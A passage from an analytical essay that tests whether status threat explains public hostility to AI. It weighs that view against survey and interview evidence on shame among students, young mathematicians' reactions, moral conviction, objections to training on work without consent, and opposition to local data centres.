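In his Lit Hub column *Apparently, comparing someone's writing to AI is now a "classist slur"*, James Folta wrote that if mocking AI images is bad classism, then saying that rich companies shouldn't take whatever they want is good classism. He had not read all of Sarkar's paper and said of it only that it seemed to make "a big claim". Sarkar concedes that some shaming is retaliation against powerful firms, perhaps the only kind available to the people affected, and that others could use his charge of classism to dismiss real complaints.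 But he doesn't say how to distinguish this shaming from the kind driven by class anxiety. Without a way to do so, he can't establish that class anxiety is more fundamental than the reasons people give.

### Masley on information without people

Andy Masley, a blogger who has written about AI and the environment, also explains hostility by status, but differently. He is puzzled by people who seem to believe at once that chatbots are stupid and useless, that they can't by definition provide anything of value, and that using them is somehow evil. He thinks these beliefs contradict each other, since a useless thing can hardly be deeply evil, and it makes little sense to call something bad at a task it can't do by definition.

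Masley's explanation is that many people judge ideas by who holds them. They read an author partly to become the kind of person who reads that author, and they trust admired people to keep bad ideas away from them. A chatbot's answer has no such person behind it. A student can learn a great deal about the philosopher Theodor Adorno from a chatbot, but that doesn't make her someone who reads Adorno. Chatbots therefore seem useless to people who want that sort of standing, and dangerous because no admired person vouches for the answers.

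Sarkar attributes the anger to people who produce knowledge and fear cheap competition, while Masley attributes it to people who consume knowledge and lose a way of gaining respect. Masley's account can therefore also explain anger in people with no professional skill, whom premise 1 leaves out. He calls it an "armchair psychology theory", says his confidence in it "isn't high", and describes the post as his "most hand-wavy". His evidence is conversations at parties and with people he knows.

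The contradiction he sets out to explain may not be much of a contradiction. Fake medicine is useless, and people reasonably call selling it evil. Someone who thinks chatbots work badly, and that companies are forcing them on everyone anyway, can be angry without being confused. A person may also be making claims about different tasks, such as that chatbots are bad at summarising and that no machine could write a real poem.

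Masley supports his view by pointing out that nobody seems to have had such a strong moral reaction to Wikipedia or to Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics. But Wolfram Alpha is a problem for his explanation, because its answers don't come from an admired author either. If people were offended by information without a person attached, it should have offended them. He could reply that nobody gains prestige from knowing who solved an integral, whereas people do care whose opinions they hold about art or politics. That is plausible, but it would mean that information detached from people causes offence only in subjects where people compete for status.

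Wikipedia covers art and politics, and most readers don't know who wrote the articles. A reader replied to Masley that people "did have a very strong moral reaction to Wikipedia" and now defend it as a human source of truth against chatbots. The reader gave no examples, but in Wikipedia's early years many teachers forbade students to cite it, at least partly because anyone could edit it.

If the reader is right, Masley was wrong to think the reaction to chatbots was unique, but a second case supports his explanation. However, the hostility toward Wikipedia faded while its articles remained anonymous, which his explanation doesn't easily explain. People may have calmed down because Wikipedia became more reliable and its articles cited named sources, or because they got used to it. The first possibility suggests that they had been worried about accuracy. A better test would be to show people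 the same chatbot answer with and without the names of respected authors who agree with it. If Masley is right, the names should reduce hostility most among people who care a lot about who holds an opinion.

### Shame among students, and slurs

*Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) describes what shaming is like for people who use AI. Between July and November 2025, trained undergraduates interviewed 19 computing students at four research universities in the United States. All 19 used AI, most of them daily. The interviewers asked who the students felt comfortable telling about their AI use and what happened when somebody saw them using it, but did not ask about shame directly.

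The students mostly hid their AI use. One closed the tab as soon as she had her answer, another switched tabs when his professor walked behind him, and another said she would turn her screen brightness down. Eight were willing to tell close friends, or people who were already using AI openly. One student felt caught "red-handed" when a neighbour asked, "are you using AI?" The same student described a class that shamed its teacher for using AI to come up with ideas.

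Some of this fits the status-threat explanation. An honours student didn't want her teacher to think she was "one of those students", and another felt "like a fraud" instead of a programmer. But they were afraid of losing respect because others might find out they used AI, not because AI could program better than they could. In these cases, the threat to status results from hostility toward AI users, so it can't be the original cause of that hostility.

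The students also don't fit Sarkar's explanation well. They were not established professionals keeping outsiders away, and at least one of them did what she condemned. She admitted to judging classmates who used ChatGPT and said this was why she wouldn't use it in front of strangers. The teacher they shamed had more authority than they did. The students may have thought it was unfair for him to use a tool that other teachers forbid, or they may have thought he should have come up with his own ideas.

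Norms about learning explain more of what the students said. Some felt like cheats even when their teachers allowed AI, and one said that relying on it for the thinking was "cheating yourself". Another, who had secretly used AI for an assignment, felt guilty when a classmate complained about a bad mark on it. Hamilton and colleagues report mostly shame and guilt, with little sign of anger. These feelings rarely stopped students from using AI, and several described using it, regretting it and using it again before the next deadline. The sample is tiny, though, and the researchers analysed the interviews with a theory of shame and guilt in mind. They also interviewed only students who use AI, and those who refuse to use it might be angrier.

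Slurs are a more public form of contempt. "Clanker", an insult for robots in the *Star Wars* franchise, spread online in 2025 as a slur for real robots and AI systems. "Slop" refers to what AI produces, though people apply it to human work as well. We can't infer much about a speaker's motives from either word. Someone may call a delivery robot a clanker because it is blocking the pavement, because they fear for their job, or because their friends find the word funny. "Clanker" imitates an ethnic slur by treating machines as a despised group. This seems closer to human uniqueness threat than to status threat, since a programmer who feared losing rank to colleagues with better tools would have more reason to insult the colleagues.

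### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians should be one of the best cases for the status-threat explanation. They earn much of their respect by being the first to prove something, and in 2026 AI began to prove results that they had failed to prove for decades. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in the field (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. If perceived loss of standing usually produces anger, we would expect young mathematicians to be furious.

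Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). They asked respondents whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had gone down. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports this and several other results.

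| Topic | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so opinions may have become gloomier since. But people chose whether to take part, and according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, the researchers warn that the sample isn't representative. The project started as a small questionnaire for a letter to the researchers' own department about the trouble AI was causing, so it probably attracted people who were troubled by AI.

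The most common response seems to be discouragement, with a good deal of grief, though none of these figures measures anger. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy". *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the written answers in detail. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and you can walk across, the respondent said, but you will never understand why the bridge has to be there because you never touched the rock in the valley.

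That respondent is mourning the loss of understanding, not of status. Most respondents said they chose mathematics to understand a field deeply, or to create or appreciate beauty, while solving problems came third. More than half would rather leave than spend their careers on "proof digestion" (explaining proofs found by machines). They resemble the workers in Jacobs' survey who valued the work itself and reacted most strongly to expected harm from AI. But few people would say on a questionnaire that they went into mathematics to be admired, so these answers probably understate how much status matters to them. Woodruff told *Scientific American* about a young colleague who felt useless, a feeling that could come from lost status as easily as from lost purpose.

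Evidence of material interest is easier to find. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that money for pure mathematics would go to private AI laboratories. One imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoctoral researcher at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI for a professor.

Many respondents have adapted to AI, though unhappily. Radar Digital reports that, of those who described how they use AI, 85% use it to search the literature and 54% to prove particular results. More than 60% pay for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of the whole sample spend $200 a month, mostly because they fear falling behind. Although 81% have considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% have decided to do so.

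In the clearest grievance in Phoenix's account, a research group showed a visitor a problem that its members had worked on for months, and everyone agreed not to use AI on it. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents complained about supervisors who answer questions with "ask AI", and about professors who send them AI-generated proofs to check. Some have stopped discussing unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers, which makes sense as a defense when a colleague with a chatbot can finish their project in a week.

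A similar case ended much better. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a team whose computation was overtaken by a man named Aluna, who used an OpenAI model. His version took 43 hours and used a method that the team would have needed months to develop. Instead of publishing first, he invited them to write a joint paper, and the team member who tells the story admires him for it. Both groups suffered a similar loss of standing when someone using AI beat them, but only the visitor had broken a promise and kept the solution from being a shared achievement. These two anecdotes suggest, but can't establish, that mathematicians resent AI users more for bad conduct than for overtaking them.

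Complaints about quality follow the same pattern. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the mathematics blogger tasmin objects to people who post important AI-generated counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing them up, which leaves mathematicians to do the rest of the work. The complaint would be just as reasonable about careless people who didn't use AI.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and academics at the University of California, Berkeley, that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and frustrated and interrupted every slide with questions. Like the graduates who booed in Florida, they were hearing about their future from someone who was unlikely to be hurt by it. Their jobs, their standing and work they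 loved were all at risk, so their anger fits premise 3, but we can't tell which loss caused it.

More established mathematicians have also protested. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. They objected to companies using unsolved problems as benchmarks for AI models. The signatories are not at risk of losing their medals, and a reasoned public argument is more opposition than hostility.

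Others are hopeful. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) expresses both excitement and grief.

Mathematicians may also be able to change what they respect each other for. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first, and to value understanding, judgement and communication instead. Departments would hire people partly for their talks, discussions and mentoring. If this worked, mathematicians could keep their standing without proving theorems faster than machines. Some of the young respondents distrust similar proposals,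 which they think come most easily to tenured professors. They doubt that anyone will pay a whole generation to explain what machines have proved, and they expect AI to take over the explaining too.

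## Moral conviction as an explanation

People whose skills AI can't devalue may still hate it because they think it is wrong. If enough people hold their view of AI as a moral conviction, the debate could be just as heated even if AI had never lowered anyone's standing. This possibility challenges premise 4, the claim that status threat does more than any other cause to make the debate heated.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht thinks moral conviction explains why conversations about AI have become "fever-pitched". He made the claim when he introduced *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), an essay by his doctoral student Victória Oldemburgo de Mello. He says her research shows that attitudes toward AI have changed from preferences into judgements of good and evil. Psychologists call this change moralization, and a moralized attitude no longer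 depends on costs and benefits. Someone who dislikes the taste of meat doesn't mind if her neighbours eat it, but someone who thinks eating meat is wrong may well mind.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises research linking moral conviction to political activity, intolerance of opposing views and resistance to majority opinion. A fairly small number of people with such convictions could therefore make a debate more heated, since they are more likely than others to join it and less likely to give way.

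### How psychologists detect a moral conviction

The usual test comes from research on "protected values", which people refuse to trade against money or other benefits. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, applied it to genetically modified (GM) plants and animals. They first asked Americans whether they opposed the technology, and then whether they agreed with three further statements, each of which tests for a different mark of moralization:

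- Consequence insensitivity: it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Quantity insensitivity: allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- Universalism: it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

Scott and colleagues relied mainly on the statement about consequences, in which respondents must assume that the risks are minor. Under that assumption, a person who opposes GM maize because it might poison people should no longer want a ban. If she still wants one, her opposition apparently rests on something else. Many people would similarly forbid the sale of human organs even if a market made everyone better off.

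In the survey, 64% of respondents opposed GM technology, and 71% of those opponents, or 46% of the whole sample, wanted a ban whatever the consequences. The share of opponents who answered this way was higher in Germany (87%) and France (93%), according to *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025).

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argued in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that the question doesn't measure what it seems to. Their example was whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but they object because it harms children, and they ignore the part about benefits because they can't imagine any. When Gray and Schein reanalysed the survey, they found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support for restrictions, even among people who said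 that risk was irrelevant. It predicted those people's answers somewhat better than it predicted everyone else's.

This is a good reason not to take the answers literally, though the correlation doesn't show that perceived risk came first. Someone who finds a crop repulsive may then persuade herself that it is dangerous. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of gene editing in farming, discusses another possibility, that some people find the trade-off itself offensive and refuse to consider it. They might tick "no matter how great the benefits" just to end the conversation.

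Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, asked 3,025 Germans further questions. Many of those who had said risks and benefits were irrelevant then gave answers that didn't fit an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that people who call risks and benefits irrelevant are expressing a strong moral belief, not literally endorsing a policy. This is a significant concession, because Yoel Inbar had helped bring the test to GM food and later worked on the AI study. The test seems to identify people who feel strongly that something is wrong, but it probably exaggerates how fixed their views are.

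Absolute opposition to something doesn't show that people are angry about it. In Scott and colleagues' survey, people who wanted GM food banned no matter what were more disgusted by it than other opponents were, but anger did not separate the two groups once the analysis took disgust into account. For fishing that kills dolphins, the result was reversed, and anger distinguished the absolute opponents. Hostility may therefore accompany some moral convictions more than others, and we can't assume that opposition to AI follows the same pattern as opposition to this kind of fishing.

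### Moral opposition to AI

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues applied these measures to AI in four studies, the second of which had two parts.

Study 1 measured moral language in news headlines from a large collection of American English. According to Inzlicht's summary, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the collection contained 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used slightly more moral language than those about GM organisms or vaccines. Moral language about AI rose after the releases of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

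That timing fits a moral reaction to a technology that had suddenly become familiar. It fits the status-threat explanation just as well, because journalists write headlines, and ChatGPT could imitate the writing they are respected for. Headlines are also a poor measure of what readers think, since an editor may choose a moral word to attract clicks.

Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the application. Most of these opponents showed all three marks of moralization. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth application, presumably chatbots. If so, the exception is important, because people argue about chatbots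 more than any other kind of AI.

These figures put an upper limit on how common moral opposition is. If more than half of the opponents of each application are moralizers, then moralizers make up between 3% and 6% of the public for the least opposed application and between 22% and 44% for the most opposed. Even the highest figure is below the 46% who wanted GM food banned unconditionally in 2013. So although the news moralized AI at least as much as GM food, the public apparently did not. Inzlicht called the moralizers a minority "despite how loud they are" in August, when he introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). This agrees with the polls, in which many more people are worried about AI than angry about it.

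The researchers then used structural equation modelling, a method for testing whether one hidden variable can account for the correlations among many answers, and found that a single factor fitted best. People who strongly opposed AI art also tended to oppose AI lawyers and AI companions, although these applications have different risks. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI. When participants explained their opposition in their own words, the moralizers mostly gave practical reasons.

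In Study 4, the researchers gave some of the same people a grading task they could do with AI's help, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, even though using it would have benefited them. If every standard deviation has the same proportional effect, a person one standard deviation above the average would use AI about a third as much as a person one standard deviation below it (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

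That is a large difference in actual behaviour, and the long delay makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to be consistent with their survey answers. But the delay doesn't show that moral conviction caused them to avoid AI. Someone who had never learned to use chatbots might have disapproved of them in the survey and still been unable to use one well a year and a half later. It would help to compare moralizers with people who opposed AI just as strongly for practical reasons. Declining to use AI is also not an act of hostility toward people who do use it.

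### Fixed views and gut feeling

Inzlicht goes further than the data in explaining these convictions. He writes that if someone gives three reasons to oppose AI and each dissolves under mild scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel." In his view, people first feel that AI is wrong and then look for reasons.

Some people give practical reasons for a moral objection to AI. If an illustrator says that image generators waste electricity, learns that hers uses less than her kettle, and then objects just as strongly on copyright grounds, electricity was probably never her reason. The finding that moralizers mostly gave practical reasons, just after saying that practical considerations wouldn't change their minds, also suggests that the reasons people state may not be the ones behind their objection.

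But people can have several good reasons at once. A juror who believes three witnesses will still vote to convict after the defence discredits one of them. People may also lead with practical reasons because they expect others to dismiss moral ones. And if Gray and Schein are right, most of these opponents really believe that AI is harmful, and they mention harm because it is what bothers them.

A larger problem is that the test varies only risks and benefits, and many principled reasons concern neither. Suppose the illustrator objects that a company trained its model on her drawings without asking. Even enormous benefits wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about consent. She will say that her view wouldn't change, and she will be counted as insensitive to consequences. But her view may still be quite sensitive to facts. She might have no objection to a model trained only on drawings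 whose makers had agreed and been paid.

The value of effort works similarly. Someone may admire a hand-carved chair because a person spent a month on it, and no improvement in machine-made chairs will change that. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, compares a preference for "human-made" work to buying fair-trade coffee or union-made goods. The buyer cares whom the money supports and needn't believe the coffee tastes better. The institute adds that in art, the product is sometimes hard to separate from how someone made it.

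The survey question does not separate two positions that philosophers distinguish. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (2023), Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof explain that an absolutist ignores consequences completely, while most people who reject pure cost-benefit thinking hold only that consequences aren't all that matters. Someone in the second group might oppose AI art over consent but accept it if it cured cancer. Jauernig and colleagues also gave 636 Germans three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, as a standard test of whether people reason or go with their first intuition. Opponents of GM crops solved an average of 0.86 puzzles and supporters 0.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The opponents were more absolutist but no less reflective, which is some evidence against the idea that fixed views come from gut feeling.

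The same survey found absolutism among both opponents and supporters of the technology. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of three absolutist statements against it, and supporters agreed with 1.42 absolutist statements in its favour, such as that it should be legal however great the risks. AI enthusiasts may also have moral convictions, for example that slowing AI down would let sick people die, and either side can make a debate heated.

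Moral opponents can also respond to arguments, if the arguments are about morality. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported this about opponents of GM food in their talk *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. That moral arguments worked where others failed suggests that the opposition is more than a feeling people justify afterward.

According to Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello grants in her August essay that a principled moral stand against AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what people know about AI. The answer depends on the merits of particular objections, so a survey can't settle it by showing that the people who hold them won't change their minds.

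### Which uses of AI people find unacceptable

People dislike some uses of AI more than others, whereas a simple gut reaction against AI might lead them to dislike most uses about equally. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 things people might do with AI or to it, and asked 589 Americans to judge 12 each. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each item and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the average ratings, with the percentage of participants who ticked each quality.

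| Use or treatment of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Giving AI false training data to bias its results | 1.50 | 57% | 45% | 95% | 34% | 40% |
| Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
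| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
| Justifying a personal decision by citing AI advice | 2.08 | 34% | 5% | 45% | 67% | 81% |
| Thanking an AI assistant and being polite to it | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between items. The researchers predicted each item using a model fitted only to the other 99, so the model was never tested on data it had been fitted to. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Consequences therefore explain most of the variation, but dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability explain much of the rest. For instance, most participants didn't call a romance with a robot risky, but they still rated it among the least acceptable items.

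Some of this success comes from the method. A participant who detests an idea may tick every bad quality on the list, and the ticks will "predict" her rating. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the ticks of people who accepted an item with the ticks of people who rejected it, and the explained variation fell to 46.6%. The two groups largely agreed about which items were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Many disputes about AI may therefore be partly about what it is good for, even when they sound moral.

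A person could defend objections to dishonesty and lost accountability in an argument. Unnaturalness looks more like a gut feeling, but it mattered at least as much. Among uses by organisations, an item that everyone called unnatural would score 2.6 points lower than an otherwise identical item that nobody did. The equivalent differences were 2.3 points for dishonesty and 1.0 for reduced accountability. Inzlicht is therefore probably right about only some of the opposition.

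These results are consistent with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found. Some people may object more to AI in general, while nearly everyone objects more to AI with nuclear weapons than to AI that drafts emails. But a general tendency to object need not be a gut feeling. Someone who thinks that all the big models depend on taking people's work without consent would oppose AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions for that one reason.

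The list is also relevant to the status-threat explanation. It included replacing a human worker with an AI that does the job more efficiently, but this was not among the 17 least acceptable items. Those were mostly about weapons, safety, intimacy and decisions over other people's lives, where hardly any of the participants had a professional reputation at stake. However, the list included nothing about AI-generated art, the first place to look for wounded professional pride.

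### Whether status threat could produce moral conviction

Moral conviction is a rival explanation only if it doesn't itself come from status threat. An illustrator who used to impress her friends may find it humiliating to say that she misses their admiration, and easier to say that image generators are theft. After saying so for a year, she may sincerely believe it. Condemning AI may also win back some of the respect she has lost, at least among other illustrators. In that case status threat would be the cause of her anger, even though she expresses it as moral conviction.

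Openly moral hostility toward AI often contains hints of status threat. The Handbasket's *Hating AI is good, actually* (2026) calls shunning AI "the human choice" and complains of a delusion that AI is "owed our respect". This moral complaint is also about who deserves respect, but it concerns respect for machines rather than for the writer, so it suggests human uniqueness threat at least as strongly as status threat.

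The same people tend to oppose image generators, legal tools and romantic companions, and this single factor is evidence against the idea that most moral opposition begins with threatened professional standing. If it did, illustrators should moralize image generators and lawyers should moralize legal tools, but neither group would have much reason to moralize romantic companions, which threaten nobody's professional reputation. A threatened illustrator might extend her objection to everything called AI, but this would explain the general pattern only if she were fairly typical of moral opponents. That is unlikely, because the workers in Jacobs' survey who most wanted recognition were the least negative about AI. Human uniqueness threat predicts the pattern more naturally, because writing love letters and painting are both things people considered human.

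The causation could also run from morality to threat, and a survey that finds moralizers feeling threatened could not show which came first.

An experiment could test whether a threat to people's status makes them more morally opposed to AI. Researchers would recruit people who are proud of a skill but have no income at risk from AI, such as amateur painters and tenured professors, and a comparison group without such a skill. After measuring everyone's moral conviction about AI, they would randomly assign participants to see real findings either that audiences now admire such skills less or that admiration has held up. They would also tell a random half of each group about an AI model whose makers had paid for all its training material with the creators' consent. Participants would then answer the moral questions again, both for AI in their own field and for AI companions. They would also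 decide whether to cut the bonus of a stranger who had openly used AI, which would measure hostility in a way that a question about bans doesn't. The researchers would repeat the measurements some months later, since an attitude may take time to become moral, and would then give better news to the participants who had been told that admiration had fallen.

If bad news about admiration made people more moralistic and punitive, and good news later calmed them, status threat would be causing some of their moral conviction. If only the information about consent made a difference, people would be responding to a principle. If neither the news nor the information about consent made a difference, Inzlicht's view would look stronger, although the participants might hold some other principle that the experiment didn't test.

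The size of each effect would matter for premise 4. Let *a* be how much the bad news raises moral conviction, *b* how much moral conviction raises hostility, and *d* how much the news raises hostility directly. The total effect of status threat on hostility is then

$$\text{total effect} = d + a \times b$$

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, all in standard deviations, status threat would raise hostility by 0.3, of which 0.2 would pass through moral conviction. A researcher who treated moral conviction as a separate cause and adjusted for it would find an effect of only 0.1 and wrongly attribute the rest to moral conviction. The information about consent helps estimate *b* because it can change people's moral conviction without changing their standing. A total effect of 0.3 among painters and professors would still not establish premise 4 if most of the angry people in the debate resembled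 the comparison group.

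## Distrust of AI companies and objections to specific harms

Most people who are angry about AI can say why. An artist may say that a company trained its model on her paintings without asking, and a farmer may say that a new data centre will drain his well. If people are mostly angry for the reasons they give, premise 4 is false, because AI companies' conduct would explain more of the anger than lost status does. These grievances, unlike moral convictions that ignore consequences, could in principle be remedied by paying the artist or building the data centre somewhere else.

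### Krugman's and Smith's explanations

In June 2026, after graduates had booed Eric Schmidt, the economist Paul Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* gave five reasons for the hostility. First, AI companies told people to expect terrible things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within five years. Second, people feel that employers and software companies are forcing AI on them. Third, data centres are a visible reminder of AI's drawbacks. Fourth, technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT existed, partly because they had let their products get worse. Fifth, people associate AI with the billionaires who promote it and expect it to make those billionaires even richer.

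None of these reasons is about losing respect. Krugman also denies that the hostility is an ordinary fear of new things, since Americans welcomed earlier information technology. A 1999 Pew survey found very positive views of computers, and in 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a good effect on the country. But nearly half of the Americans Scott and colleagues surveyed wanted genetically modified food banned whatever its benefits, so the reaction to AI is less unusual than Krugman suggests.

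Krugman thinks executives made their alarming predictions to impress investors and to scare businesses into buying AI. He infers this from who stood to gain, but an executive may also predict mass unemployment because he expects it. Either way, people who heard the predictions had reason to be afraid, including for their status, so this part of Krugman's account doesn't rule out the status-threat explanation.

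The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Why Americans fear the AI future* (2023) that Americans fear AI because they watched technology fail for decades to produce the fast, widely shared income growth of earlier times. In his view, they came to see the economy as zero-sum, where one person's gain is another's loss, and so they expect any new technology to create losers. He contrasted them with the Chinese, 65% of whom said in a 2018 survey that they expected AI to create jobs rather than destroy them, compared with 23% of Americans.

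People who are angry about AI rarely mention slow growth when they explain why. Smith uses it to explain why they are so ready to believe that AI will hurt them, which fits Shoss and Ciarlante's finding that workers in unequal countries see more of a threat from robots and AI. But American inequality had also been rising for a long time in 1999 and 2015, when Krugman's surveys found that the public viewed computers and the companies behind them favorably. Slow growth also can't easily explain why concern among Americans under 30 rose by 13 percentage points in three years. Smith may have identified a reason for the general level of pessimism, but something more recent must have added to it.

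### Training on work without consent

Companies have trained image and text generators on enormous numbers of works without asking the people who made them. Schweidel (2024), in *Generative AI and Artists*, notes that American screenwriters' and actors' unions demanded informed consent and fair payment for such use, and that authors have sued over it.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) gives survey results from about 250 artists. While 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 81% thought that companies should have to disclose in detail which works they train on. Many artists therefore want disclosure without seeing a threat. The survey also asked what compensation they would consider fair:

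| Preferred arrangement | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Some form of payment, such as a flat fee or a share of revenue | 34% |
| No payment, but nobody may profit from the model | 27% |
| No payment, and no such condition | 25% |
| None of the listed options, or something else | 14% |

The groups in the table combine eleven narrower answers. Only a third of the artists asked for money, though we would expect most to do so if they objected mainly because they were losing income. About a quarter would let a model use their work for free as long as nobody made money from it. These artists seem to object to exploitation, and a company couldn't win them over with a licence fee.

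Artists who fear for their standing should care most about who gets the credit. On the survey's one question close to this, whether AI artwork in an artist's style should be the artist's property, artists were divided, with 44% saying yes and 36% no. They are united in demanding openness about training data, which does little for anyone's prestige. The survey didn't measure anger, though, and the angriest artists may be the ones who want ownership.

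In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted companies to ask before training on their work, and almost all said that AI was not yet good enough to replace that work. Their wish to be asked didn't depend on feeling outdone by AI, although many worried about what it would be able to do later. Some pointed out that a person who consents today might refuse once the technology improves, so asking once isn't enough.

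People who make no art share part of the complaint. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), members of the public gave the most credit for authorship of an AI-generated image to the person using the generator and the people whose work had trained it. In June 2026, 77% of British adults named the use of personal data without consent as a negative impact of AI (Office for National Statistics, 2026). Personal data isn't the same as artwork, but the objection to using it without consent is similar, and hardly any of these adults could be defending a reputation for skill. The status-threat explanation predicts that the complaint would come mostly from artists and writers, but many other people share it.

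### Data centres near people's homes

Far more Americans oppose local AI data centres than call AI harmful on balance. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed one in their area in March 2026, with 48% strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and Gallup has never found more than 63% opposed in 25 years of asking.

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April, half mentioned the centres' use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself, so only a minority gave that as their reason.

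The status-threat explanation predicts more opposition among people whose standing depends on education and skill. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition to local data centres by education, income or age. Opposition varied much more with concern about the environment. Among people who worried about environmental quality, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Objections about water and pollution therefore seem to be sincere.

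The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 61% opposed a local data centre, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. These figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter did. Annenberg also compared people who use AI a lot with people who don't:

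| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to be bad for the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| A few times | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 60% |

At least 31% of the heaviest users oppose a local data centre but don't expect AI to be bad for the country. They may like using a chatbot but not want the noise of a data centre near their homes, just as people who fly regularly can object to a new runway nearby.

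This is good evidence that the grievance is real, but it complicates Krugman's claim that data centres are among the reasons people hate AI. Opposition to them rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. If data centres were turning people against AI in general, that share should probably have risen too, though the effect may take longer to appear. For now, data centres explain anger at planning meetings much better than they explain contempt for colleagues who use chatbots.

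### AI that people did not ask for

Krugman complains that Google replaced its search engine with AI and gave users no way to opt out. He adds that many employers are making their staff use AI, partly because financial markets reward companies for adopting it. Such changes can annoy people who do not object to AI when they choose to use it.

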